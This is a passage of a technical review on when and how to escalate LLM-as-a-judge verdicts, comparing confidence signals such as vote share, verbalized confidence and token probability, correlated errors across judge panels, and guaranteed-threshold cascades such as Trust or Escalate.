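Suppose a system escalates 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong. A larger model that corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 25% of the right ones wrong gains 12 answers and loses 10. A human expert who corrects 90% and spoils 5% gains 54 and loses 2. Vote share determines only e, the error rate among escalated answers, which is 60% in both cases. The failed cascade is therefore a reason to be wary of using GPT-4.1 as the second opinion, but not of escalating to a competent human.

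In one of Sethi's experiments, the confidence signal was agreement across reworded prompts, which is related to sampling spread. It ranked answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990, but the system that acted on it did no better than a single answer from the same model and used more than four times as many calls.

Ding found vote share more useful for saving samples. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus used an average of 19.8 samples per question, compared with 50 in the full run, and the error rate stayed at 60.3%. For mini with chain-of-thought, the rule saved 82% of samples. Stopping makes sense once the answers agree because further samples would mostly repeat the same answer, even when agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

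### Stated confidence and token probability

Ding also compared vote share with two other signals, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The first, verbalized confidence, was the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100 that the model gave its own answers. The second, P(True), was the probability the model assigned to the token "True" rather than "False" when shown its most common answer.

Vote share had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by verbalized confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. The order reversed on the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the average error rate among accepted answers across all thresholds, so lower is better. Verbalized confidence had an area of 0.30 and vote share 0.44. Averaging the signals' ranks into one score gave the lowest calibration error, at 0.13.

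None of these differences is reliable. With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.31 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.54. The software also could not read the model's verbalized confidence rating on 11 of the 50 questions, so the results for that method cover only the remaining 39, which Ding describes as a favourable subset. On AIME, where mini got almost everything wrong, the software could read only 3 of 50 ratings, and they averaged 0.92.

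The evidence for verbalized confidence is clearer in larger experiments. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. Reasoning models, which Ding left out, write a long chain of thought before each answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Questions | Vote share, 8 samples | Verbalized confidence, 1 sample | Verbalized confidence, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
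|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.754 | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.803 |

Vote share is clearly informative here, including on GPQA, but it takes a lot of compute. Outside mathematics, eight samples generally did only slightly better than a single stated confidence. The gap was larger in some subjects, such as law, where vote share reached 0.668 with eight samples and verbalized confidence only 0.594. Averaging the two signals over two samples did about as well as or better than eight samples of either one. The crowding at the ceiling may explain this. Two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves most items tied, and the stated confidence can rank the items within each group.

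Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found a wider gap between verbalized confidence and agreement with newer models on 99 general-knowledge questions. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement between the first answer and three further samples. All three extra samples repeated the mistake on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors the exact values mean little, but the repeated errors match what Ding saw. These results may not carry over to judges rating their own verdicts, because a model's confidence may be more reliable for facts than for judgments of essay quality.

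### Evidence in favour of disagreement as a warning

The strongest support for escalating on disagreement comes from *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at a student workshop of the ACL, the main conference on language processing. Two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models answered each of 130 prompts five times at temperature 0.7. The paper measures disagreement by the entropy of the five answers, which it calls answer instability.

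When all five answers sampled for a prompt agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases, or 9.5%. When they did not all agree, it was wrong in 61 of 99, or 61.6%. A human who read every prompt with a split vote would read 19% of the prompts and catch 60% of the errors. Reading the same number at random would catch about 19% of them.

The 30 constraint prompts, one of three kinds of task, make instability look more useful than it is. Each prompt set a formal rule, such as writing a sentence without any digits, and a program checked each response. The paper treats the program's pass or fail results as the answers and measures their entropy. Instability had an AUROC of 0.963 on these tasks, but a system with such a program can reject the failed responses directly and does not need the entropy. The AUROC was 0.680 on school maths problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions.

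The constraint tasks account for 30 of the 101 errors, and an AUROC of 0.963 is possible only if nearly all of those 30 had split votes. The 40 unanimous errors must therefore come almost entirely from the 71 errors on maths and multiple-choice questions, which means that more than half of those 71 were unanimous. The error rate among unanimous answers was low largely because the models were accurate, at 81% overall. In Ding's GPQA runs, by contrast, GPT-4.1 was wrong more often than right.

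*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an even higher AUROC, 0.999, for Google's small model Gemma 3 4B on general-knowledge questions. The signal, which Cacioli calls self-consistency, is the number of samples out of ten that match the answer key. This differs from vote share, since a question that gets the same wrong answer ten times would have a vote share of 1 but scores 0 on Cacioli's count. A system in use has no answer key and could not compute the count. The result is also close to circular, because it predicts whether an answer is right from how often the same model got that question right. Of 2,000 training questions, Gemma got 963 right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times, leaving 308 in between.

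Signals that need no answer key did far worse on the same model. The entropy of the probabilities for the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, as the confidence Gemma stated was almost always close to certainty. Cacioli then trained the model to state confidences based on the counts of correct samples, which raised the AUROC of verbalized confidence to 0.774 on new questions. This use of the answer key is legitimate because only training requires it, but the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% during that training.

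## Errors that every sample repeats, and what a second model adds

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same error in every sample and tested whether a second model helps find such errors. They recorded a model's answer with sampling switched off, drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. The models answered trivia and science questions rather than judging output.

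The study covered nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size. Spread can therefore reveal a smaller share of a large model's errors than of a small one's.

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets.

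| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Entropy, the only detector here that uses sampling spread, did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. This follows almost by definition, because these errors have no spread and some correct answers have a little. The other detectors also got worse, which is more informative. A model that repeats an error also tends to give it a high probability, so using token probabilities instead of votes catches only a few of the errors that spread misses.

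Reasoning before answering may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. This is compatible with the finding in *The Hot Mess of AI* that variance makes up more of the error when models reason longer, because a model that is right half the time and gives the same wrong answer the other half has high variance even though its wrong answers always match.

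### Using a second model's hidden states

Hidden states are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues trained one probe on the model that wrote the answer. They then gave the question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on its hidden states, and combined the two error scores:

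score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on validation data. The table above shows results for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

Some of this gain comes from combining two different models, and some from the second model being better. For science answers written by Qwen2.5-7B, the probe on Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on a smaller Llama model had an AUROC of only 0.813 alone, but the two together reached 0.845, so the weaker probe added information. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.869, but the best value of λ, the weight on the second model, was 1, which ignores the first model.

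The method needs labelled answers and access to hidden states, which companies that sell models through an API do not usually provide. A simpler check is to ask a second model the same question and see whether its answer differs. This works if the two models rarely make the same mistake. In this study, on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

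### Judges that make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch found far more overlap between judges. On nine sets of human-graded items, they compared the probability-only judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They counted how often the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev when Jev was wrong.

Judges that choose from a few rating levels will often give the same rating by chance, especially if all are strict. The study therefore calculates each language model's expected rate from how often it gives that rating to other items with the same criterion and human grade.

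| Test set | Verdicts that repeat Jev's error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 62.6% | 54.0% |
| FED-Turn (single chatbot turns) | 59.7% | 37.4% |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 64.8% | 44.4% |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 58.5% | 26.9% |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 67.5% | 33.3% |
| USR-TC (chat about topics) | 64.8% | 36.8% |
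| USR-PC (chat in a persona) | 57.7% | 38.9% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 58.4% | 27.1% |

The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident. On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven rating sets, the language models repeated its answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with 50.3% expected by chance. For the Decider, the overlap was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%, though its errors on ELLIPSE overlapped no more than expected by chance. Confidence here is based on the probabilities that Jev and the Decider return, not on sampling spread.

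Some of these verdicts may not be errors. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of them. But doctors were unanimous on 11 of 12 confident errors from HealthBench, and on those 12 the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected.

Several things could explain the contrast with the 9.6% overlap between Qwen and Llama. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, while a rating scale has only a few, and Tan and colleagues counted a match only if Llama made the same mistake on every sample. The rubric judges also all read the same criteria, which may omit conventions that the human raters followed. Rao and Callison-Burch's result is the better guide for judges, and Ding's finding that GPT and Claude models share confident errors is consistent with it.

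### When disagreement between judges is informative

Suppose three judges each give a wrong yes-or-no verdict on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of items and all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2%. They are therefore unanimous on 52.0% of items, and about 1.5% of those unanimous verdicts (0.8/52.0) are wrong.

Now suppose that all three judges err on the same 10% of items. To keep each judge's total error rate at 20%, let each err independently on one ninth of the other items. The table shows the results for 1,000 items in both cases.

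| | Independent errors | 10% of items fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 512 | 632 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 101 |
| Split, majority right | 384 | 237 |
| Split, majority wrong | 96 | 30 |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

With independent errors, a human who reads the 480 split items finds 96 of the majority's 104 errors. With shared errors, the human reads 267 split items and finds 30 of 131 errors, fewer than the roughly 35 expected from reading 267 items at random. In the shared-error case, unanimous verdicts are wrong more often (13.8%) than majority verdicts on split items (11%).

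Disagreement is therefore informative when most of the judges' errors are not shared. Repeated runs of one judge are the least favourable case, and a second judge helps to the extent that its systematic errors fall on different items from the first judge's.

### How many independent votes a panel gives

A panel, or jury, is a group of different judges that vote on the same item. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), Verga and colleagues proposed panels of smaller, varied models in 2024 and found that these panels outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge, but in Kohli's own tests the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

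Kohli estimates how many independent judges would give as much information as a panel of k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, the panel has k effective votes, and if ρ is 1, it has one. The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the panel has. In the example with shared errors, ρ is 0.44, so the three judges give about 1.6 effective votes.

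*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used the same formula for small open models and leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that check labels for online shops.

| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Whether one sentence follows from or best explains another | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
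| The same nine (Kohli) | Choosing the better answer | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six commercial and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.19 | 3.8 |
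| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | Checking product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mixing model families helped more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, in line with Althoubi's result.

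GPT, Claude and Grok were each right on 91 to 93% of the comparisons, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Faulty labels could account for part of this, because every good judge will be marked wrong on a mislabelled comparison. When judges are wrong on only 8% of comparisons, a few faulty labels make up a large share of their apparent errors.

Adding the five small models to the six commercial ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The small models were wrong on about a third of the items, and often on different ones from the commercial models. If a system escalates disagreements, adding the small models would send humans many items that the stronger judges had got right. The number of effective votes is therefore a poor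 way to choose a panel unless accuracy is considered too.

A panel with highly correlated errors can still help decide which items to send to a human. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items in one dataset, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On the other 681 items, where at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. A human who read all the disputed items would find about 250 of the 280 errors, whereas reading 681 items at random would find about 190. The human would still have to read about two thirds of the dataset.

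### Several judges or several samples

A panel of three judges takes as many calls as sampling one judge three times, but it can cost more or less depending on which judge it replaces. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times. One verdict from each of the three language models therefore costs about as much as 14 from Luna, but less than half as much as three from Gemini.

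A fair test would compare repeated samples from the best judge with one sample from each judge in a panel, using the same budget and the same human-labelled items. Both systems would escalate the same number of items, and the better system would leave fewer errors among the verdicts it accepted. Ideally, both would also return the best judge's verdict, so that any difference in errors would come from which items they escalated and not from the accuracy of the panel's vote.

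Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, but with models that answered questions, translated and summarized. They compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models of similar size, so both versions should take roughly the same compute. They measured disagreement by how much the answers differed in meaning. The five-model version had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15. The practical gain was smaller. When the system withheld the least certain 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was at most 3 percentage points higher than with the single-model version, and on two tasks it was lower.

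*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a similar comparison with judges that looked at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicted which had done better with real visitors. The system accepted only unanimous verdicts, which the study scored with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement with the real outcome and 1 is perfect agreement. Sixteen votes from Gemini 3 Flash gave a kappa of 0.31 at 25% coverage. Eight votes from Flash and eight from Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 0.34 at 26%, a difference within the noise. The mixed panel cost nearly twice as much because Pro costs about 2.8 times as much as Flash.

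This is weak evidence against panels in general, because both models come from Google and the task may be close to impossible. Fifteen professionals who run such tests were right on 48.5% of a sample of 50, so asking them would have been no better than chance. Dooskin's company also sells these predictions, though the study reports many negative results.

Other panel studies do not settle the question. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, used labelled items to decide which judges were worth calling. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, their method used about 3.5 calls per item and reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge and 66.9% for all seven judges together. On a large set of chatbot comparisons, it chose just one judge, but they did not test repeated sampling of that judge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are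 We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report gains of up to 15% from panels, but they measured the consistency of the verdicts rather than their accuracy.

The evidence also conflicts on when to consult a second model. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models separated right from wrong answers best where a model's own samples agreed most. That is a reason to consult a second model on unanimous items, which many cascades accept without doing so. This would require many extra calls, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was unanimous on seven of every eight comparisons in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. It might also catch few errors when the second model is another judge. On Jev's most confident errors, only 10 of the 252 verdicts from other judges differed from Jev's.

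## Simulated annotators and a guaranteed threshold: Trust or Escalate

Other judges often miss the errors that a judge makes confidently, but human labels can show how common those errors are. In *Trust or Escalate* (ICLR 2025), Jung and colleagues use a few hundred labels to set a confidence threshold above which the judge is guaranteed to agree with humans at least as often as the user requires. The system escalates items below the threshold to a stronger model, and gives no verdict if the strongest model is also unsure. A developer could send those remaining items to a human.

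### Confidence from simulated annotators

The judge compares two answers to the same query. Jung and colleagues put a few of one person's past choices into the prompt and ask the judge to predict that person's choice on the new pair. They do this for N people, with K examples from each, and average the probabilities that the judge assigns to each verdict. The confidence is the larger average:

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from person j)

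Here x is the pair and y is a possible verdict. If five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.75. Confidence falls when the prompts lead to different verdicts or when every prompt gives a probability close to 0.5. The measure is a token probability averaged over different prompts, not sampling spread. Each prompt needs one call, and the judge writes no assessment.

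The table compares this measure with others for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval (replies to instructions) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). All rows with examples use five prompts of five examples each.

| Confidence signal | AUROC, AlpacaEval | ECE, AlpacaEval | AUROC, TL;DR | ECE, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no examples | 0.642 | 0.217 | 0.731 | 0.196 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.550 | 0.215 | 0.548 | 0.194 |
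| Examples with random labels | 0.705 | 0.113 | 0.734 | 0.079 |
| Examples with majority labels | 0.718 | 0.106 | 0.755 | 0.062 |
| Examples from individual annotators | 0.723 | 0.095 | 0.755 | 0.039 |

The row with random labels is a control. Its prompts contain the same kind of examples, but the annotator's supposed preferences are random, so the judge can't learn anyone's taste from them. On AlpacaEval these prompts still produce 0.063 of the 0.081 gain in AUROC over plain token probability, so most of that gain doesn't come from simulating people. On TL;DR they produce only 0.003 of the 0.024 gain, so real preferences seem to help more with summaries. For calibration, the control accounts for about 85% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and about 75% on TL;DR.

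Two explanations remain for the effect of the random-label prompts. Seeing any examples may make the judge less overconfident, or averaging over five different prompts may cancel some of the quirks of each. Another experiment in the paper suggests that averaging matters less. On ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the full system accepted 60.9% of items with one simulated annotator and 63.2% with five. Disagreement can only be measured with more than one annotator, so it added about two points of coverage, and the five prompts cost more than four times as much as one.

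### Sampled reasoning and semantic entropy

The paper comes closest to testing sampling spread in an appendix. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote 20 chains of reasoning for each pair before giving its verdict. Jung and colleagues derived four signals from the 20 runs. The first averages the probability of the verdict over the runs. The second measures how much wording the chains share. The third uses a separate model to group chains with the same meaning and counts the groups. The fourth, semantic entropy, also accounts for the probability of each chain.

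| Confidence signal, Mistral-7B | AUROC, AlpacaEval | AUROC, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no reasoning | 0.457 | 0.613 |
| Token probability averaged over 20 reasoned runs | 0.527 | 0.637 |
| Shared wording | 0.478 | 0.520 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.513 | 0.545 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.572 | 0.650 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.632 | 0.654 |

The average over reasoned runs is the measure closest to vote share. If the reasoning nearly settles the verdict, each run's probability is close to 0 or 1, and the average is close to the fraction of runs that chose that verdict. This average scored 0.527 on AlpacaEval, hardly better than chance. Semantic entropy almost matched simulated annotators on TL;DR, but it measures variation in the arguments, and a judge can reach the same verdict through different arguments.

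This gives reason to doubt that drawing 20 samples is worthwhile, but only with a weak judge. Mistral-7B agreed with humans on just 62 to 67% of these pairs, and Jung and colleagues did not repeat the test with GPT-4. They also did not report plain vote share for any judge.

### Finding a threshold that carries a guarantee

Given a confidence measure, the developer chooses a maximum error rate α and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails. An error here means disagreeing with the human label, or with the majority where several people labelled the item. For each candidate threshold λ, the developer counts the calibration items with a confidence of at least λ and the errors among them. With n accepted items and k errors, the upper bound on the true error rate is

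R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent items when each has a probability R of being wrong. The bound is the highest error rate that has a probability of at least δ of producing as few errors as were observed. It is exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation.

With 100 accepted items, an error target of 10% and a 10% allowed chance of failure, a threshold passes with five errors but fails with six. If the true error rate were 10%, five or fewer errors would occur only 5.8% of the time, so five errors are good evidence that the true rate is lower. The upper bound on the true rate is then 9.1%. Six or fewer errors would occur 11.7% of the time, so with six errors the bound is 10.3%, above the target even though the observed error rate is only 6%.

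The safety margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. A threshold can pass with up to 14 errors among 200 accepted items (7%), or up to 87 among 1,000 (8.7%). With fewer than 22 accepted items, it fails even if there are no errors.

Testing many thresholds and keeping the best would undermine the bound, because each test adds another chance that a bad threshold passes by luck. The usual correction requires stronger evidence from every test, which lowers coverage. Jung and colleagues avoid this correction with fixed-sequence testing. They test thresholds from highest to lowest and stop at the first failure. The invented example below uses the same 10% targets.

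| Threshold | Items accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | Fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 9.5% | Not tested |

The system uses 0.90. The search can end on a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the highest such threshold passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Testing in this order therefore requires no correction for multiple tests. However, the search can stop too early when confidence ranks items badly. Here, the threshold of 0.80 would have passed on its own and doubled the number of accepted items, but the search never reached it.

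Unlike sampling spread alone, this procedure responds to systematic error. If a judge is often confident and wrong on the calibration items, the search returns a stricter threshold or accepts nothing. However, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted items. A system that accepts 900 easy items with 5% errors and 100 hard ones with 50% errors has an overall error rate of 9.5%, which meets a 10% target. A developer who needs reliable verdicts on hard items has to calibrate on them separately.

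### From cheap judges to strong ones

The main experiments use a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order. Jung and colleagues calibrate Mistral on the whole calibration set, GPT-3.5 on the items that Mistral did not accept, and GPT-4 on what remains. Each judge is allowed a third of the total chance of failure, δ, so the whole cascade fails with probability at most δ. The overall error rate cannot exceed that of the worst judge. Splitting δ makes each test stricter. With a total δ of 10%, a judge that accepts 100 calibration items may make at most four errors instead of five.

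Each experiment used 500 calibration items and 1,000 random splits of the data. The success rate is the share of splits in which agreement with humans on the accepted test items reached the target of 90% on TL;DR and 85% on ChatArena.

| Method | Coverage, TL;DR | Success, TL;DR | Coverage, ChatArena | Success, ChatArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every item | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accept if confidence is at least the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
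| GPT-4, calibrated without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Calibrating without a margin takes the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate is under the target. This misses the target about half the time, as expected, because the estimated error rate is as likely to be too low as too high. The guaranteed cascade accepted about as many items and met the target in nine splits out of ten. It also used more judges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

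Of every 100 summaries in TL;DR, Mistral and GPT-3.5 gave verdicts on about 16 each and GPT-4 on about 24, leaving 44 without a verdict. On ChatArena, GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 43% less than GPT-4 with the same five prompts, but almost three times as much as a single GPT-4 call per item. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than the single call.

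Some of the pairs the cascade declines may not have a clear answer. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human judgments on each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% on pairs it declined. Annotators choosing at random would average about 69 to 75% in panels of that size, so agreement on the declined pairs was only modestly above chance. Asking one more person about those pairs would often add another opinion where annotators already disagree.

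The guarantee requires new items to resemble the calibration items. Trust or Escalate tests a violation of this condition by taking the calibration chats from one set of chatbots and the test chats from another. Coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%, but the success rate was still 91.0%. This is reassuring for a company that replaces its chatbot while users keep asking similar questions, but it is weak evidence that the guarantee would hold for a different kind of task.

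These figures are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the three judges. Coverage and the best order of a cascade both depend on the models in it, although the threshold search does not.

### Later tests on other judges

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with open models on four datasets. Its AUROCs for three judges support the doubt about simulated panels. Five simulated annotators beat a single randomly chosen one in seven of twelve comparisons, and the average gain over all twelve was 0.002. Five annotators beat plain token probability by 0.07 to 0.10 on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless replies. On the other three datasets, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.02.

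The guarantee did worse, with only two of eight cascades with simulated annotators reaching the required 90% success rate when the target was 85% agreement and the permitted failure rate was 10%.

| Dataset | Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B: coverage | Success | Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B: coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 52.6% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 84.8% | 74.0% |
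| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 42.5% | 37.0% |

Jin and colleagues' explanation, that confidence does not always rise with human agreement, can't fully explain the failures. As the invented example shows, a dip in agreement makes the search stop early and lose coverage, but it does not make it accept a bad threshold more often than δ allows. Noise in the test sets could explain some of the failures, since the theorem concerns the true error rate and the experiments measure agreement on a limited number of items. But noise could not explain why both cascades had a 0% success rate on HH-RLHF when they used plain token probability and accepted 59% and 72% of the items. A search that met the theorem's conditions would rarely accept so many items at too high an error rate, so the implementation or the data probably violated those conditions. The results still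 show that a developer should check the success rate on fresh labels.

Their own remedy is a small neural network that learns to predict agreement from the judge's probabilities under many selections of examples. It had the highest success rate in all eight cases, but reached only 51.6% and 42.8% on HH-RLHF. It also needs about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset and, with five examples from each of five annotators, 155 prompts per item.

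Confidence ranks items less well when the judge has more than two answers to choose from. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter threshold went with lower agreement, where 0 means never and about 0.5 means the order is random. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this rate rose from 0.14 with five candidate summaries to 0.34 with twenty. Their system first narrows the candidates to a short list that probably contains the human favourite, then picks one only if it is confident enough. Each step has its own guarantee, and the combined guarantee is the product of the two. If the list contains the favourite 90% of the time and the choice from it is right 90% of the time, the combined guarantee is 81%.

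Another criticism concerns coverage: Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that exact bounds with fixed-sequence testing reject too many items.

### Cascades with current models

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a cheap judge, but uses newer models than Jung and colleagues did, with Jev first and GPT-6 Astra second. Jev, which returns only probabilities, judges each pair in both orders, and the system accepts its verdict if the average probability is at least 0.9. The signal is therefore the verdict's probability across the two orders, and again not sampling spread.

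The researchers fixed the threshold before looking at the 1,610 test pairs. The system passed 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. It reached 93.4% accuracy for 41% of the fee of using GPT-6 alone, which reached 92.5%. A cascade can beat its stronger judge because the two judges make different errors, and Jev was right on some pairs that GPT-6 would have missed.

The system saves less on hard material. On JudgeBench, where the judge must decide whether answers about maths, code and logic are correct, it escalated 65% of the pairs and scored 92.2%, slightly below GPT-6's 93.0%. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, it escalated 74%, matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and saved a quarter of the fee. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that a cascade with Jev as the first judge matched the best language-model judge on seven of their test sets at less than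 half its cost.

Li, Miao and colleagues compared two ways of using about 100 labelled pairs to choose a threshold that loses at most two percentage points of accuracy relative to the stronger judge. One keeps the observed loss within that limit, and the other keeps a cautious estimate of the loss within it. The chance of exceeding the limit was about 45% with the observed loss and about 5% with the cautious estimate. Jung and colleagues saw similar results when they calibrated with and without a margin, though their models and target were different.

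Jev's confidence was a poorer guide to whether its verdict was correct when the worse answer was written more elaborately. Its AUROC was 0.76 on those pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs of matched style. On free prose with no reference text, the AUROC was 0.50, the level of chance, so no threshold would have helped. A cascade also can't correct errors that both judges make. GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench and repeated the other 15.

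A weak first judge can make selective escalation pointless. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an open model called CLM that agreed with the stronger judge on only 34 to 66% of items. The system had to escalate 92 to 100% of items to retain at least 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy on the calibration data. Escalating the same number of items at random worked about as well.

### Searching the web before abstaining

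A stronger judge helps if it knows something that the first one doesn't, and so can a search engine. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, from August 2026, applies this to judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct without seeing a reference answer. The judge's uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False", so this is another token-probability signal. The system works in two steps:

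1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If the uncertainty is at most t₁, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the new uncertainty is at most t₂, it accepts the new verdict, and if not, it abstains.

Calibration searches for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most items while keeping the exact binomial bound within the error target. The table shows coverage at a 20% error target for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judging answers from another copy of itself.

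| Questions | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Accuracy on all items without search | Accuracy on all items with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 71% | 84% |
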